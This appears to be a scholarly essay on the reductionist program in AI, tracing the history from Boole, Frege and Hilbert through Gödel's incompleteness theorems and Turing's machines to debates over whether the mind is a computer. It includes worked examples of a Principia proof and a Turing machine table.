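# The Reductionist Program in AI: From the Mechanisation of Logic to the View That Cognition Is Computation

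## What the reductionist program set out to reduce, and the logic it started from

The reductionist program in artificial intelligence and the philosophy of mind is the attempt to explain thinking as nothing more than rule-governed operations on symbols. It grew out of mathematical logic. In the 1930s logicians worked out how far a list of rules can replace the understanding of a person who proves a theorem or does a sum, and over the next forty years engineers, psychologists and philosophers applied their results to thinking in general. By the 1970s many of them held that planning a journey or understanding a sentence is just computation. Other philosophers and cognitive scientists disputed almost every step in this development.

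The reductionist argument is that reasoning is proof, proof is applying rules to symbols, and a machine can apply such rules, so an account of what the machine does can explain thinking.

Each link in the chain is a separate claim, and a person can accept one and deny the next. People guess, weigh odds and notice what matters, which does not look much like proof. A written proof may be a string of rule applications even if mathematicians do not find their proofs by applying rules. The British mathematician Alan Turing defended a further claim in 1936, that a machine can follow any rule a clerk could follow without thinking. The conclusion also needs a premise missing from the chain, that people reach their answers in something like the way the machine does. Matching answers do not establish this, since a pocket calculator and a child can both get 7 × 8 right by different methods.

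The word "reduction" also covers three different projects here, and it is easy to credit one with the successes of another. Between 1879 and 1913, Gottlob Frege in Germany, then Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell in Britain, tried to reduce mathematics to logic by defining numbers in logical terms and deriving arithmetic from logical laws. In the 1920s, David Hilbert and his group at Göttingen worked on reducing proof to symbol manipulation, though Hilbert denied that logic alone could provide a foundation for mathematics. The attempt to reduce thinking to computation began in the 1940s, and it joined two subjects, logic and the study of minds, that Frege had thought it a blunder to mix.

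### Laws of thought

Long before AI, Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz (1646–1716) planned a universal notation in which correct reasoning would be "no more praiseworthy than calculating large numbers without any error", as Marciszewski quotes him in *The Two Origins of Modern Logic 1879, 1936*. Leibniz made little progress, but the English mathematician George Boole got much further. Logicians in the tradition of Aristotle had catalogued the valid forms of a few simple arguments. Boole gave general algorithms for arguments of any complexity, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *George Boole* (2010).

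Boole let a letter such as x stand for a class of things, say sheep. Then xy is the class of things that are both x and y, 1 is the class of everything, 0 is the empty class, and 1 − x is everything that is not a sheep. Most of the familiar laws of algebra still hold, and Boole added the law xx = x, because the things that are sheep and also sheep are just the sheep. Subtracting xx from both sides gives x − xx = 0, or x(1 − x) = 0, which means that nothing is both a sheep and not a sheep. Boole could thus derive the ancient principle of contradiction from his new law using school algebra.

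Boole meant the title of his 1854 book, *The Laws of Thought*, fairly literally. He wanted to find the laws of the "operations of the mind by which reasoning is performed", and in an earlier paper, *The Calculus of Logic*, he had traced the laws governing classes to "the constitution of the intellect". But he did not study people reasoning, and held that one clear instance is enough to reveal a law of the mind with certainty, so many more observations would add nothing. Burris (2022), in *Annotated Logic Chapters from Boole's Algebra of Logic*, concludes that Boole offered no significant insight into how the mind works, which seems fair on the evidence of the book. Patton, in *Laws of Thought and Laws of Logic after Kant*, reads him more sympathetically. She places Boole in a British tradition that took from Immanuel Kant the idea that logic concerns how people ought to think, and argues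 that his laws of thought were never merely psychological. Boole also did not extend these laws to the whole mind, and the last chapter of the book separates feeling and moral judgment from formal reasoning.

Many German philosophers of the next generation held that logic is a branch of psychology, a view that came to be called psychologism. One standard argument for it was that logic is the theory of judgments, concepts and inferences, which are mental things, and since psychology studies mental things, logic belongs to psychology. John Stuart Mill had already traced the principle of contradiction to experience, and in particular to the fact that belief and disbelief are mental states that exclude each other.

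Frege replied by distinguishing being true from being taken to be true, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychologism* (2007) explains in detail. A psychological law can give the conditions under which people accept a judgment, but people also accept false judgments, so no such law settles whether the judgment is true. Turning the law into advice to think as people generally do would only require conforming to present habits, and would give no standard for judging those habits. Frege was especially critical of the logician Benno Erdmann, who had identified truth with general agreement. For Frege, the laws of logic were "boundary stones set in an eternal foundation", which thought can overrun but cannot move.

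In the *Begriffsschrift* ("concept-script") of 1879, Frege gave the first axiomatic system of logic, with rules for "all" and "some" and for relations such as "lies between". He wanted to know whether arithmetic follows from logic alone, so he had to stop intuition from slipping in unnoticed. In the preface, which Heck (2019) quotes, he describes the effort "to keep the chain of inferences free of gaps". He did this by making every step depend only on the form of the written expressions. Applying such rules takes no insight, so a machine could in principle operate the system.

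### A formal system at work

In 1902 Russell showed that Frege's system was contradictory by pointing to the class of all classes that are not members of themselves, which is a member of itself if and only if it is not. The three volumes of Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica* (1910–1913) derive a large part of mathematics from stated axioms, under restrictions meant to block such classes.

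*Principia* is the model for what logicians now call a formal system, which consists of symbols, axioms and rules of inference that a person can apply by attending only to the shapes of the symbols. An axiom is a formula that one may write down without proof. A rule of inference allows one to write down a new formula given certain earlier ones. One must also be able to check mechanically whether a formula is an axiom and whether a step obeys a rule.

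The simplest part of *Principia* is its propositional calculus, the logic of "not", "and", "or" and "implies", in which whole sentences are the smallest units. Here are two of its axioms, with ∨ for "or" and → for "implies":

1. (p ∨ p) → p
2. (q → r) → ((p ∨ q) → (p ∨ r))

Two rules do the work. Substitution allows one to replace a letter by any formula, provided one does so everywhere the letter occurs. Modus ponens allows one to pass from X and X → Y to Y. Now substitute in axiom 2, putting (p ∨ p) for q and p for r:

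((p ∨ p) → p) → ((p ∨ (p ∨ p)) → (p ∨ p))

The part before the main arrow matches axiom 1 sign for sign. So modus ponens applies, and what remains is a theorem:

(p ∨ (p ∨ p)) → (p ∨ p)

Anyone can check this proof without knowing that ∨ means "or". Finding it is harder, because the rules determine which steps are legal but not which one to take. That difference became important in the 1950s, when Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon chose these pages of *Principia* to test a theorem-proving program.

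A formal system is consistent if no statement can be proved along with its negation. Consistency is the minimum requirement, because every statement can be proved in an inconsistent system. A system is complete if, for every statement in its language, either the statement or its negation can be proved. It is decidable if some mechanical method can determine, for any statement, whether it has a proof.

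The propositional calculus is decidable because one can list every combination of true and false for the letters in a formula and check each. Each extra letter doubles the list, from sixteen combinations for four letters to 1,024 for ten. The English economist and logician William Stanley Jevons mechanised a version of this method in his "logic piano", announced in 1869. According to Aspray, in *Logic Machines*, it was a box about three feet high with a keyboard; the user keyed in the premises, and rods removed from its face every combination that conflicted with them. Jevons gave up a ten-term version because it would have filled one side of his study. His critic John Venn, who devised the Venn diagram, objected that nobody ever met a syllogism hard enough to need the machine. So by 1870 a machine could carry out some logic, although only a fragment too weak to express arithmetic.

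### Hilbert's plan

*The Rise and Fall of the Consistency Programme* (Glasman, 2026) begins the story at the 1900 congress of mathematicians in Paris. Hilbert announced there that every mathematical question can be solved in a finite number of logical steps, and that the most important thing to show about any set of axioms is that they never lead to a contradiction. He was answering the physiologist Emil du Bois-Reymond, who in 1872 had told German scientists that there were things they would never know.

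*Principia* gave Hilbert's group a precise enough logic to work with, and in 1917 Hilbert believed that Russell had more or less solved the problem of consistency, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hilbert's Program*. He later changed his mind. Whitehead and Russell had needed an axiom that there are infinitely many objects, and the axiom of reducibility to recover some of the ordinary mathematics that their own restrictions had blocked. In *The Foundations of Mathematics*, Hilbert (1927) objects that both axioms are substantive assumptions without a consistency proof.

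Classical mathematics was also under pressure from the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer and his followers, the intuitionists, who rejected much standard reasoning about infinite collections, including the free use of the principle that a statement is either true or false. Zach, in *Hilbert's Program Then and Now*, describes Hilbert's answer, from 1921. Mathematicians should first write all of classical mathematics as formal systems, then prove those systems consistent by "finitary" means, that is, by reasoning about finite strings of signs so elementary that even Brouwer could not object. For example, one can see that 11 followed by 111 makes the same row of strokes as 111 followed by 11. Floyd (2023), in *"Surveyability" in Hilbert, Wittgenstein and Turing*, stresses Hilbert's demand that people be able to take in a proof and agree with certainty about what is on the page, and finds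 the same demand in Turing's work.

The plan depends on the formula (A and not-A) → B, which can be derived for any B from the axioms for "not". If a system contained proofs of some statement and of its negation, then by substitution and modus ponens it would also contain a proof of 0 ≠ 0. So to show that the system is consistent, it is enough to show that no legal sequence of formulas ends in 0 ≠ 0. This turns a worry about the whole of infinite mathematics into a question about which strings of signs the rules can produce.

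Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann posed the problem of decidability, the *Entscheidungsproblem*, in their 1928 textbook. They asked for a procedure that would tell, for any formula of first-order logic (the propositional calculus plus "all" and "some" applied to individuals), whether it is valid. Marciszewski explains that such a procedure would settle every question of provability in every theory with finitely many axioms. The axioms of such a theory can be joined into one formula A, and a statement B is a theorem exactly when A → B is a valid formula of first-order logic.

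At a congress in Bologna in the same year, Hilbert mistakenly reported that his collaborators had proved number theory consistent, and he said that only an elementary theorem was missing for analysis. John von Neumann later found the flaw in Ackermann's proof.

### What Gödel proved

In September 1930 Hilbert told an audience in Königsberg, "We must know. We shall know." The day before, in the same city, the Viennese logician Kurt Gödel had announced the first of his two incompleteness theorems, both of which he published in 1931.

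Under Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, in the form J. Barkley Rosser gave it in 1936, every consistent formal system in which one can carry out a certain amount of elementary arithmetic has a statement in its language that can be neither proved nor refuted in the system. Under the second theorem, the consistency of such a system cannot be proved within the system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* gives the exact conditions. The axioms must be mechanically recognisable. Taking every true statement of arithmetic as an axiom would give a complete system, but there would be no mechanical way to tell which statements were axioms. The arithmetic must include both addition and multiplication. Seven simple axioms are enough for the first theorem, and the standard proofs of the second need slightly more.

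Gödel coded each formula and proof as a number, which is possible because each is a finite string of signs. The statement "x is the code of a proof of the formula coded by y" then becomes a relation between numbers that the system can express. Gödel constructed a sentence G that is equivalent, within the system, to the claim that no number codes a proof of G. If G had a proof, that proof would have a code number, which the system could verify by calculation. The system would then also contain a refutation of G and be inconsistent. To show that G has no refutation either, Gödel needed a slightly stronger assumption than consistency, which Rosser made unnecessary by altering the sentence. *Gödel's theorems* (Detlefsen, 1998) explains that the second theorem comes from carrying out the argument that G has no proof inside the system itself. That yields a proof of "if the system is consistent,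 then G". A proof of consistency within the system would therefore give a proof of G, which a consistent system cannot contain.

The incompleteness theorems concern provability in one system at a time. They do not show that some truths can never be proved, though popular accounts often say so. Adding G to a system as a new axiom gives G a one-line proof, but the enlarged system has an undecidable sentence of its own. The theorems also do not apply to every theory. The arithmetic of addition alone is complete and decidable, and Alfred Tarski showed the same for elementary geometry. First-order logic is "complete" in a different sense. Gödel proved in his 1929 dissertation that every formula true under all interpretations has a proof.

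The first theorem ruled out Hilbert's aim of completeness, because no single formal system can answer every question of arithmetic, let alone of mathematics. The second theorem ruled out a finitary consistency proof, assuming that all finitary reasoning can be written out inside the systems in question. Gödel and Hilbert's assistant Paul Bernays at first left that assumption open, but almost all logicians have accepted it since about 1934. Gerhard Gentzen did prove elementary arithmetic consistent in 1936, using a form of induction that goes beyond what the system itself allows. There is still some dispute over which theorem defeated Hilbert's program. Craig Smoryński argued that the first was enough, because Hilbert needed every elementary statement provable by infinite methods to be provable by finitary ones. Michael Detlefsen replied that Hilbert needed only that infinite methods never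 contradict the finitary ones.

In a complete system, one can decide any statement by listing all possible proofs until either the statement or its negation turns up. Gödel's 1931 incompleteness result ruled out this method but left open whether decidability could be established another way. In 1936, Alonzo Church and Turing independently showed that it could not for first-order logic.

None of this undermined the reduction of proof to symbol manipulation. Gödel's argument relies on that reduction, since he could code proofs as numbers only because proofs can be checked mechanically. Philosophers later used his theorems to argue against mechanism, the thesis that the mind is, or is equivalent to, a machine.

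### Logic as a record of thinking

Brouwer had complained that Hilbert was turning mathematics into a game with formulas. In his 1927 lecture, Hilbert replied that the rules of the game express the technique of human thinking, and that the basic idea of his theory was to record the rules "according to which our thinking actually proceeds". The word "actually" makes this a claim about what people do, and Frege, who had died two years before, would very likely have objected to it. Hilbert's evidence was that thinking runs parallel to speaking and writing, in which people form statements and put them one after another.

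The German quarrel over psychologism was fiercest between 1890 and 1914, and the side that became famous insisted that logic was separate from psychology and was not a model of the mind. Yet in 1943, less than thirty years after the quarrel died down, the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts used logic to model the mind, publishing a model of nerve cells written in the propositional calculus.

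The reductionist program remains coherent despite Frege's distinction. An adding machine conforms to the laws of arithmetic although arithmetic is not a theory of gears. Likewise, a brain might contain a mechanism whose steps conform to the laws of logic although logic is not a theory of brains. But if the laws of logic hold regardless of what anyone thinks, success in logic cannot show that people think by applying them. Evidence for that has to come from studying people, which neither Boole nor Hilbert had done.

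## Turing's analysis of calculation, and what it proves about minds

In 1935 Turing, then a young mathematician at Cambridge, learned of Gödel's theorems and Hilbert's decision problem from Max Newman's lectures (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Alan Turing*). To prove that no procedure exists for a problem, one has to rule out even procedures that nobody has thought of yet, so Turing needed an exact account of what a procedure is. He got it by imagining a clerk calculating with pencil and paper and asking what the clerk does. Thousands of people did this work for a living at the time, and their job title was "computer".

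Logicians call a method that such a clerk can use an effective procedure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* gives four conditions for one. The method consists of finitely many exact instructions, and it yields the result in finitely many steps if nobody makes a mistake. A person can carry it out with only pencil and paper, and needs no insight or ingenuity. For example, checking a formula of the propositional calculus by listing every combination of true and false is an effective procedure. However, the word "insight" is too vague to support a proof about all possible procedures.

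### The clerk's work

Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, breaks the clerk's work into the smallest steps. The clerk writes symbols on paper ruled into squares, like a child's arithmetic book. Schoolchildren use both dimensions to line up their columns, but calculation doesn't require this, so Turing replaces the page with a tape one square wide.

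The clerk can use only finitely many symbols, since if there were infinitely many, some would differ too little to tell apart. This doesn't restrict what the clerk can calculate, because people can always write strings of symbols, as they do with long numbers. The clerk can also take in only a limited number of squares at once. Nobody can tell at a glance whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number. The clerk has to look several times, and Turing assumes that each new look falls within some fixed distance of the last.

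Turing argues that a clerk can jump straight to a distant marked square, as a reader turns to a numbered theorem, only while the numbers are short. To find Theorem 157767733443477 in a very long paper, the reader would have to compare two numbers figure by figure, perhaps ticking the figures off in pencil, and that is itself a calculation made of small steps.

The clerk's next step depends on the symbols in view and on what Turing calls the clerk's "state of mind". A clerk who is carrying a one is in a different state from a clerk who is carrying nothing. Turing assumes that there are only finitely many relevant states, again because infinitely many would include some too similar to tell apart. A clerk who needs to remember more can write it down.

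Turing offers another version of the argument for readers who distrust its reliance on states of mind. In this version, the clerk does one step at a sitting, then goes away and forgets all about the work. Before leaving, the clerk must write a note that explains how to do the next step and how to write the next note. This note, which is just a string of symbols, replaces the state of mind.

On either version, the clerk changes a symbol or looks at a nearby square at each step, and then perhaps passes into a new state. A machine with one internal setting for each of the clerk's states can do the same. Turing concedes that any argument for this conclusion must rest on intuition. But his argument is very persuasive, because it is hard to think of a routine step that it leaves out. Turing modelled the machine on the clerk, which is why the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein could later describe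 Turing's machines as humans who calculate.

### A machine that adds one

A Turing machine has a tape of squares that can be extended as far as necessary, a head that scans one square at a time, and a finite table of rules. For a given state and scanned symbol, a rule specifies what to write, which way to move and which state to enter. The table below adds 1 to a binary number, where 1, 10, 11 and 100 stand for one, two, three and four.

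| State | Scanned symbol | Write | Move | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seek | 0 | 0 | right | Seek |
| Seek | 1 | 1 | right | Seek |
| Seek | blank | blank | left | Carry |
| Carry | 1 | 0 | left | Carry |
| Carry | 0 | 1 | none | Stop |
| Carry | blank | 1 | none | Stop |

To add one to 1011, which is eleven, the machine starts in the state Seek on the leftmost digit. For four steps it moves right without changing the digits. At the fifth step it scans the blank after the number, moves back one square and goes into the state Carry. It is now on the last 1, which it changes to 0 before moving left. It does the same to the next digit, which is also a 1. At the eighth step it scans a 0, changes it to 1 and stops. The tape now holds 1100, which is twelve. The last row of the table is for numbers such as 111, where the carry runs off the left-hand end and the machine has to write a new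 digit.

The names Seek and Carry are there only to help the reader. A person could follow the table without knowing that the marks stand for numbers, just as one can check a proof in *Principia* without knowing what its symbols mean. Unlike this machine, Turing's own machines never stop, because he designed them to print the digits of infinite decimals. His first example prints 0 and 1 alternately forever.

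### One machine that imitates all the others

Turing next showed how to write any table of rules as a string of symbols. State 1 is DA, state 2 is DAA and so on. A blank is D, the symbol 0 is DC and the symbol 1 is DCC. The rule "in state 1, on a blank, print 0, move right and go into state 2" becomes DADDCRDAA. Replacing each character with a digit turns the whole table into a single number. The number of the machine that prints 0 and 1 alternately is 31332531173113353111731113322531111731111335317.

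Since a table can be written as a string of symbols, one machine can work on the table of another. Turing described a universal machine that starts with another machine's coded table on its tape. Next to the table it keeps a record of the contents of the other machine's tape, the square that machine is scanning and its state. The universal machine compares the latest record with the coded rules, one symbol at a time, until it finds the rule that applies. It then writes out an updated record and starts again. Its own table is fixed and finite, but it can imitate much more complicated machines because their rules are all on its tape.

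Like Turing's universal machine, a modern computer stores its programs in the same form as its data. The universal machine also mattered for theories of the mind because it showed that two machines built identically can differ in ability solely because of the symbols stored in them. Before Turing, it was natural to suppose that a machine with a new ability must have new parts.

### Why the decision problem has no solution

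Turing now needed a problem that no machine can solve, and he found one about machines themselves. He calls a machine "circle-free" if it goes on printing 0s and 1s forever when started on a blank tape, and "circular" if it prints only finitely many.

Suppose a machine D could determine, from any machine's number, whether that machine is circle-free. Then one could combine D with the universal machine to make a new machine, H. H goes through the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, using D to test each. When D finds the first number that belongs to a circle-free machine, H imitates that machine until it gets its first figure, and prints the figure. For the second circle-free machine, H prints that machine's second figure, and so on. H never gets stuck, because D always gives a result and a circle-free machine always reaches the figure H needs. So H prints forever, and is circle-free.

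But H has a number of its own and eventually reaches it. D must then classify H as circle-free. Suppose H is the thousandth circle-free machine on the list. It must now print the thousandth figure of its own sequence. It can get this figure only by imitating itself, and the imitation reaches the same point and needs the same figure. H therefore never prints the figure, which makes it circular. This contradicts D's classification, so D cannot exist.

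Turing then shows how to build D using a machine that tells whether any given machine ever prints a 0, so no machine of that kind exists either. Finally, for each machine M, he constructs a formula of first-order logic that describes M's rules and can be read as "M prints a 0 at some point". The formula is provable exactly when M prints a 0. A machine that could decide which formulas are provable could therefore decide which machines print a 0, which is impossible.

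This proves only that no Turing machine can solve Hilbert's problem. To conclude that no effective procedure can, one also needs the premise that Turing machines can do everything a clerk can do.

### The Church–Turing thesis

That addition is the Church–Turing thesis, the claim that every function computable by an effective procedure is computable by a Turing machine. Church, at Princeton, had given a negative answer to Hilbert a few months before Turing. He defined effective procedures as calculations in the lambda calculus, a notation in which calculation proceeds by repeated substitution. Turing heard of this while preparing his paper and added an appendix outlining a proof that the two definitions cover the same functions.

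In the same year Emil Post, in New York, independently described a worker at a row of boxes who can only mark a box, erase a mark, check for a mark or move to the next box. Post criticised Church for presenting his proposal as a definition. Post considered it a "working hypothesis" that needed "continual verification", because it was a discovery about the limits of human mathematical powers.

The evidence for the Church–Turing thesis is strong. Every function that people have found an effective way to calculate has turned out to be Turing-computable, and several very different definitions of effective calculation have picked out the same class of functions. The definitions might conceivably agree because they all overlook the same thing. Turing's analysis addresses this worry because it starts from what a human clerk can do rather than from a mathematical notation. Gödel, who had called Church's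 proposal "thoroughly unsatisfactory", seems to have accepted the thesis only after he saw Turing's version.

### From the thesis to the mind

The thesis does not imply that the mind is, or is equivalent to, a Turing machine, though many writers have drawn that conclusion from it. The thesis is about what people can do while working under the clerk's restrictions, which exclude insight and ingenuity by definition. Applying it to everything people do would require first showing that all thinking is effective calculation, which is what these writers' argument was supposed to prove.

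Piccinini (2007), in *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy*, credits the philosopher Jack Copeland with naming the mistake, and finds what may be the earliest example in von Neumann, who argued in 1951 that a suitable network of idealised nerve cells can produce any behaviour that can be described completely and unambiguously in words. In 1990 the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland wrote that a computer with the right program and enough time and memory can compute any "rule-governed input–output function". Turing's theorem supplies a counterexample. The function that has the value 1 for every machine that at some point prints a 0, and the value 0 for every other machine, is completely definite, but no computer can compute it.

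Both supporters and critics of AI have made the mistake. Proudfoot and Copeland, in *Turing, Wittgenstein and the Science of the Mind*, find it in Newell, one of the founders of AI, and in John Searle, one of its best-known critics, who thought the thesis trivially guarantees that a computer can simulate the brain. Even Gödel read Turing's analysis as an argument about the mind in general, and complained in a 1972 note that Turing had ignored the mind's capacity to keep developing. But Turing's 1936 argument does not need to deny that capacity, because it is about a clerk following a fixed procedure.

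Someone who already believes that brains compute, in the sense that clerks do, can soundly conclude from Turing's thesis that a Turing machine could compute the same functions.

Replacing the Church–Turing thesis with a claim about physics would not show that the mind is a computer. The weaker claim is that a Turing machine can compute whatever any computing mechanism can. Piccinini finds this plausible for any machine people could build, but it leaves open whether the brain is a computing mechanism. The stronger claim is that every physical process is Turing-computable. This would cover the brain, but Piccinini objects that genuinely random processes are exceptions. It would also cover the weather, so it could not help explain what is special about minds. A process can also be computable without computing anything, as a planet's motion is when an astronomer calculates its path.

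Another argument is that the brain is equivalent to some Turing machine because it is finite, and any finite list of inputs and outputs can be put into a table for a Turing machine to look up. Proudfoot and Copeland reply that although a brain receives only finitely many inputs in a lifetime, there may be no limit to the inputs it could receive, just as there is no limit to the number of English sentences. The voltage across a cell's membrane might also take any of indefinitely many values. They conclude that whether the brain is equivalent to a Turing machine is an empirical question.

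In 1950 Turing agreed that the nervous system is "certainly not a discrete-state machine" (one that jumps between sharply separate states rather than varying continuously), but he thought that a digital computer could still give the right sort of answers. Asked for the value of π, a computer imitating a continuous calculating device could choose at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with 3.14 the most likely. This is a good reason to think that imitation is possible, but that would not make the brain a Turing machine. Neither a successful imitation nor a look-up table would explain how a brain arrives at its answers.

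### What Turing himself believed

In 1987 the philosopher Stuart Shanker claimed that Turing thought his 1936 work entailed mechanism and made this a central point of a 1947 lecture. Proudfoot and Copeland reject the claim. Turing had proved that no Turing machine can carry out certain well-defined tasks, which showed how a mind could fail to be equivalent to one, and they see no reason to think he missed this. They agree that he was a mechanist. He called the brain a digital computing machine in the 1947 lecture, and in 1948 he conjectured that the cortex is something like a universal machine.

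The best evidence on this dispute is Turing's 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. In it he admits to having "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature" for his views about thinking machines, and he offers his beliefs as conjectures. He would hardly have written this if he thought he had proved mechanism in 1936.

*Was Turing a (Computational) Mechanist?* (Stacewicz, Kubiak and Greif, 2024) argues that mechanism was for Turing a method of inquiry and not a doctrine about what minds are. It draws on a 1939 work in which he held that no formal logic can wholly eliminate the need for intuition in mathematics. In the same work he imagined a machine connected to an "oracle", which supplies answers that no machine could work out and which he said "cannot be a machine". The paper also cites a student essay of his about spirit acting on the atoms of the brain, and a 1950 passage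 in which he calls the statistical evidence for telepathy "overwhelming".

The student essay is weak evidence for what Turing thought almost twenty years later. Stacewicz and colleagues also hold that he called the brain a machine only metaphorically, which is hard to reconcile with his conjecture about the cortex. But they seem right that he left the larger question open. In 1950 he compared the mind to an onion whose skins are the functions that can be explained mechanically, and asked whether stripping them away would ever lead to the "real" mind or only to a last skin with nothing in it. He did not answer, and he said he did not intend such passages as convincing arguments.

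### Gödel's theorem as an argument against mechanism

Other philosophers have used the logical results of the 1930s to argue for the opposite conclusion. In *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961), a response to Turing's 1950 paper, the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas claims that Gödel's theorem proves mechanism false. In a 2003 retrospect, *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, he admits that Turing's theorem is easier to prove and applies to machines more directly, but he chose Gödel's because it raises questions about truth. If Lucas is right, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* points out, then "strong artificial intelligence" is also impossible, meaning that one could not, even in principle, build a machine with all the cognitive abilities of a human being.

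One can set out the argument like this:

1. Suppose that some machine is a complete model of Lucas's mind, so that it can produce exactly the arithmetical truths that Lucas can establish.
2. Every machine is a formal system in concrete form, and the statements it produces are the theorems of the system.
3. This system is consistent, and contains enough arithmetic for Gödel's theorem to apply.
4. So there is a sentence G that the machine cannot produce.
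5. Lucas can see that G is true.
6. So Lucas can do something that the machine cannot, and the machine is not a complete model of his mind.

The problem is in step 5. Gödel's reasoning shows only that if the system is consistent, then G is true. The machine can produce this conditional statement too. To conclude that G is true, Lucas has to know that the system is consistent, and since the system is supposed to be a model of his own mind, he has to know that he himself is consistent. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam, who later used Turing machines as a model for mental states, made essentially this objection in 1960, before Lucas's paper appeared.

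People are not good at knowing whether a system is consistent. Frege trusted his own system until Russell found a contradiction in it. Lucas replies that human contradictions are like occasional faults in a working machine, because people give up a contradiction when they notice it, whereas an inconsistent system can prove anything. But people can be ready to correct contradictions without knowing that none remain. A computer program can also withdraw a statement when it finds a conflict. Its output is then no longer the list of theorems of a formal system, because a formal system never withdraws a theorem, so step 2 fails as well.

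Lucas also presents his argument as a contest. The mechanist proposes a machine, and Lucas wins by finding its sentence G. To be sure of winning every time, he would have to be able to tell whether each machine the mechanist proposes is consistent. A system is consistent if a machine that lists its theorems never prints a contradiction, and it follows from Turing's work that no machine can correctly settle all questions of this kind. So if Lucas assumes that he can settle them, he assumes from the start that he is not a machine.

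Turing had discussed an argument of this type in 1950, calling it "the Mathematical Objection". If a machine that answers questions is asked whether another machine would ever answer "Yes" to anything, and the two machines are related in a certain way, the first will give a wrong answer or none. Turing accepted this, but said nobody had proved that the human intellect is free of such limits. He added that people often give wrong answers too, so they have little reason to feel superior, and that a person who catches out one machine has triumphed only over that machine, while others may be cleverer.

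In his reply to Lucas, *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962), C. H. Whiteley compared Lucas's argument to a "logical conjuring-trick". He proposed a sentence to the effect that Lucas cannot consistently assert it. Everyone else can see that the sentence is true, while Lucas cannot say so without contradicting himself, but this hardly shows that other people have a different kind of mind from his.

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). One objection is that the rules governing a mathematician's thinking may be too complicated for anyone to check that they are consistent. Penrose replied that mathematicians do not accept results on the authority of obscure rules but insist on reducing each step to something obvious. Proofs can be reduced this way, but the process that produces a proof can be far too complicated to survey even if every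 line of the proof is simple. Penrose thought that the brain must use some physical process that no computer can simulate.

*Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (Chalmers, 1995) points out that Penrose's second book on the subject, *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), contains two separate arguments. In the better-known one, Penrose concludes that mathematicians do not find truths by using an algorithm that they know to be sound, that is, to yield only truths. Even if he is right, they might be using a sound algorithm without knowing that it is sound.

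The other argument, which Chalmers thinks more interesting, is harder to answer. Suppose that I am a certain machine. I believe that I am sound, so I conclude that the machine is sound, and that it remains sound if I add the statement that I am that machine. I can therefore see that the Gödel sentence of this enlarged system is true. But the system cannot prove the sentence, although it is supposed to include everything that I can work out on the assumption that I am the machine. Penrose blames the assumption that I am a machine. Chalmers replies that even without it, Gödel's methods can lead to a contradiction for anyone who is certain of being sound and can reason about their own beliefs in ordinary ways. So the assumption to give up is that we know we are sound, which was also the weak point in Lucas's argument.

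Gödel argued more cautiously in a 1951 lecture that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine, even in pure mathematics, or there are mathematical problems that no human could ever solve. If some machine captured everything that people can prove, no human could prove its sentence G. Gödel allowed that the two alternatives might both be true. He was inclined to believe the first, but did not claim that his theorem established it. Koellner quotes Gödel's view that the second would count against the idea that people invented mathematics, since "the creator necessarily knows all the properties of his creatures". Gödel's either-or statement is much more secure than Lucas's conclusion, although it too assumes that human mathematics is consistent.

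### Teaching a machine

Turing is famous for a theorem in logic, but his later papers on machine intelligence are mostly about learning, not about building intelligence out of axioms and rules of inference. In *Intelligent Machinery*, a 1948 report for the National Physical Laboratory, he took the human brain as his guide and argued that a machine, like a person, needs a suitable education to realise its potential.

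Turing's report describes "unorganised machines", networks of simple units connected more or less at random. Each unit has two inputs and outputs 0 if both are 1, and 1 otherwise. Turing also described connections that outside signals could switch on or off, so that a trainer could gradually organise the network. He suggested that an infant's cortex is also an unorganised machine. Proudfoot and Copeland think he was probably the first to consider building a computer from randomly connected, neuron-like parts. People usually credit the psychologist Donald Hebb, whose book appeared in 1949, with the idea of organising such a network by training. Turing's report remained unpublished until the late 1960s and had little influence.

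According to Stacewicz and colleagues, Turing thought that intelligence requires both "discipline" and "initiative". A universal machine has perfect discipline because it follows its instructions exactly. Initiative involves searching for a solution to a problem, a better arrangement of the network, or knowledge that other people already have.

The 1950 paper is best known for Turing's imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with whether a digital computer could do well in this game. He guessed that the program would need about a billion binary digits. He estimated that sixty people, each writing a thousand digits a day as he did, could finish it in fifty years if they discarded nothing.

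Turing thought there must be a faster way than writing a program to simulate an adult's mind. One could write a much simpler program to simulate a child's mind, and then educate it. The teacher could use rewards and punishments, but these convey very little information, so the machine would also need to take instructions in some language. Turing had tried to teach a machine of this kind, and reported that it learned a few things but that his methods were too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

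Turing considered giving the child machine a complete system of logical inference from the start, though its reasoning would not have to satisfy strict logicians. It could do without Russell's restrictions on classes, for example, and still avoid the fallacies they prevent, just as people can avoid falling over unfenced cliffs. He thought it more important for the machine to learn which rule to apply next, since that choice makes the difference between "a brilliant and a footling reasoner".

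Turing also saw that learning seems to conflict with the idea of a machine, because it requires the machine's rules to change, while fixed rules determine everything a machine does. He answered that the rules that change during learning are different from the permanent ones that describe how the machine works, and drew a parallel with the Constitution of the United States. A teacher might know little about what was going on inside the machine, and the machine would make mistakes, because what it had learned would never be completely certain. Turing held that intelligent behaviour departs slightly from the "completely disciplined behaviour involved in computation".

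Turing made a related distinction in reply to the argument that no set of rules could cover everything a person might do. He agreed that this was true of "rules of conduct", meaning rules that people can consciously follow, such as stopping at a red light. But he said there might still be "laws of behaviour", such as that a person will squeak if pinched, and that failing to find such laws does not show that there are none. As an example, he described a small program he had written for the computer at Manchester, which took any sixteen-figure number and gave another number in return. He defied anyone to work out from its outputs what it would do next.

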